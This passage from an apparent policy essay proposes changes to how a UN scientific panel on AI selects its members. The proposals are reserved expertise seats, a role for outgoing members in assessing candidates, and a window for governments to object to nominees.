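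The next call could also be more specific about expertise. In their Oxford proposal, Morse and colleagues wanted to assign some seats to particular subjects, such as AI's impacts or risks, and to tell candidates in advance what each job involved. Reserving a few seats for economics, law and cybersecurity would fill the most obvious gaps in the present membership. It would also make selection harder, because each reserved seat leaves less room to balance regions and genders.

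A bolder change would be to give scientists more say in the selection. The outgoing members could assess applicants' expertise instead of ITU, ODET and UNESCO, and leave the balance of the list to the Secretary-General. The outgoing members know what the work requires and have no UN programme to protect. But they might favour people who share their views, so they should not have the final say. Any member applying for another term would also have to stay out of the assessment.

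Other UN panels could copy the open call and the Assembly vote fairly easily. Even the nuclear war panel would probably have won such a vote, since 136 states had supported its creation and only three nuclear powers had opposed it. But a vote on the whole list cannot resolve a dispute about one person. The rules for a future panel could give governments a few weeks to object before the Secretary-General submits the final list, and require him to answer their objections in writing. He could then replace a candidate whose conflict of interest he had missed, and keep one whose nationality was the only objection.
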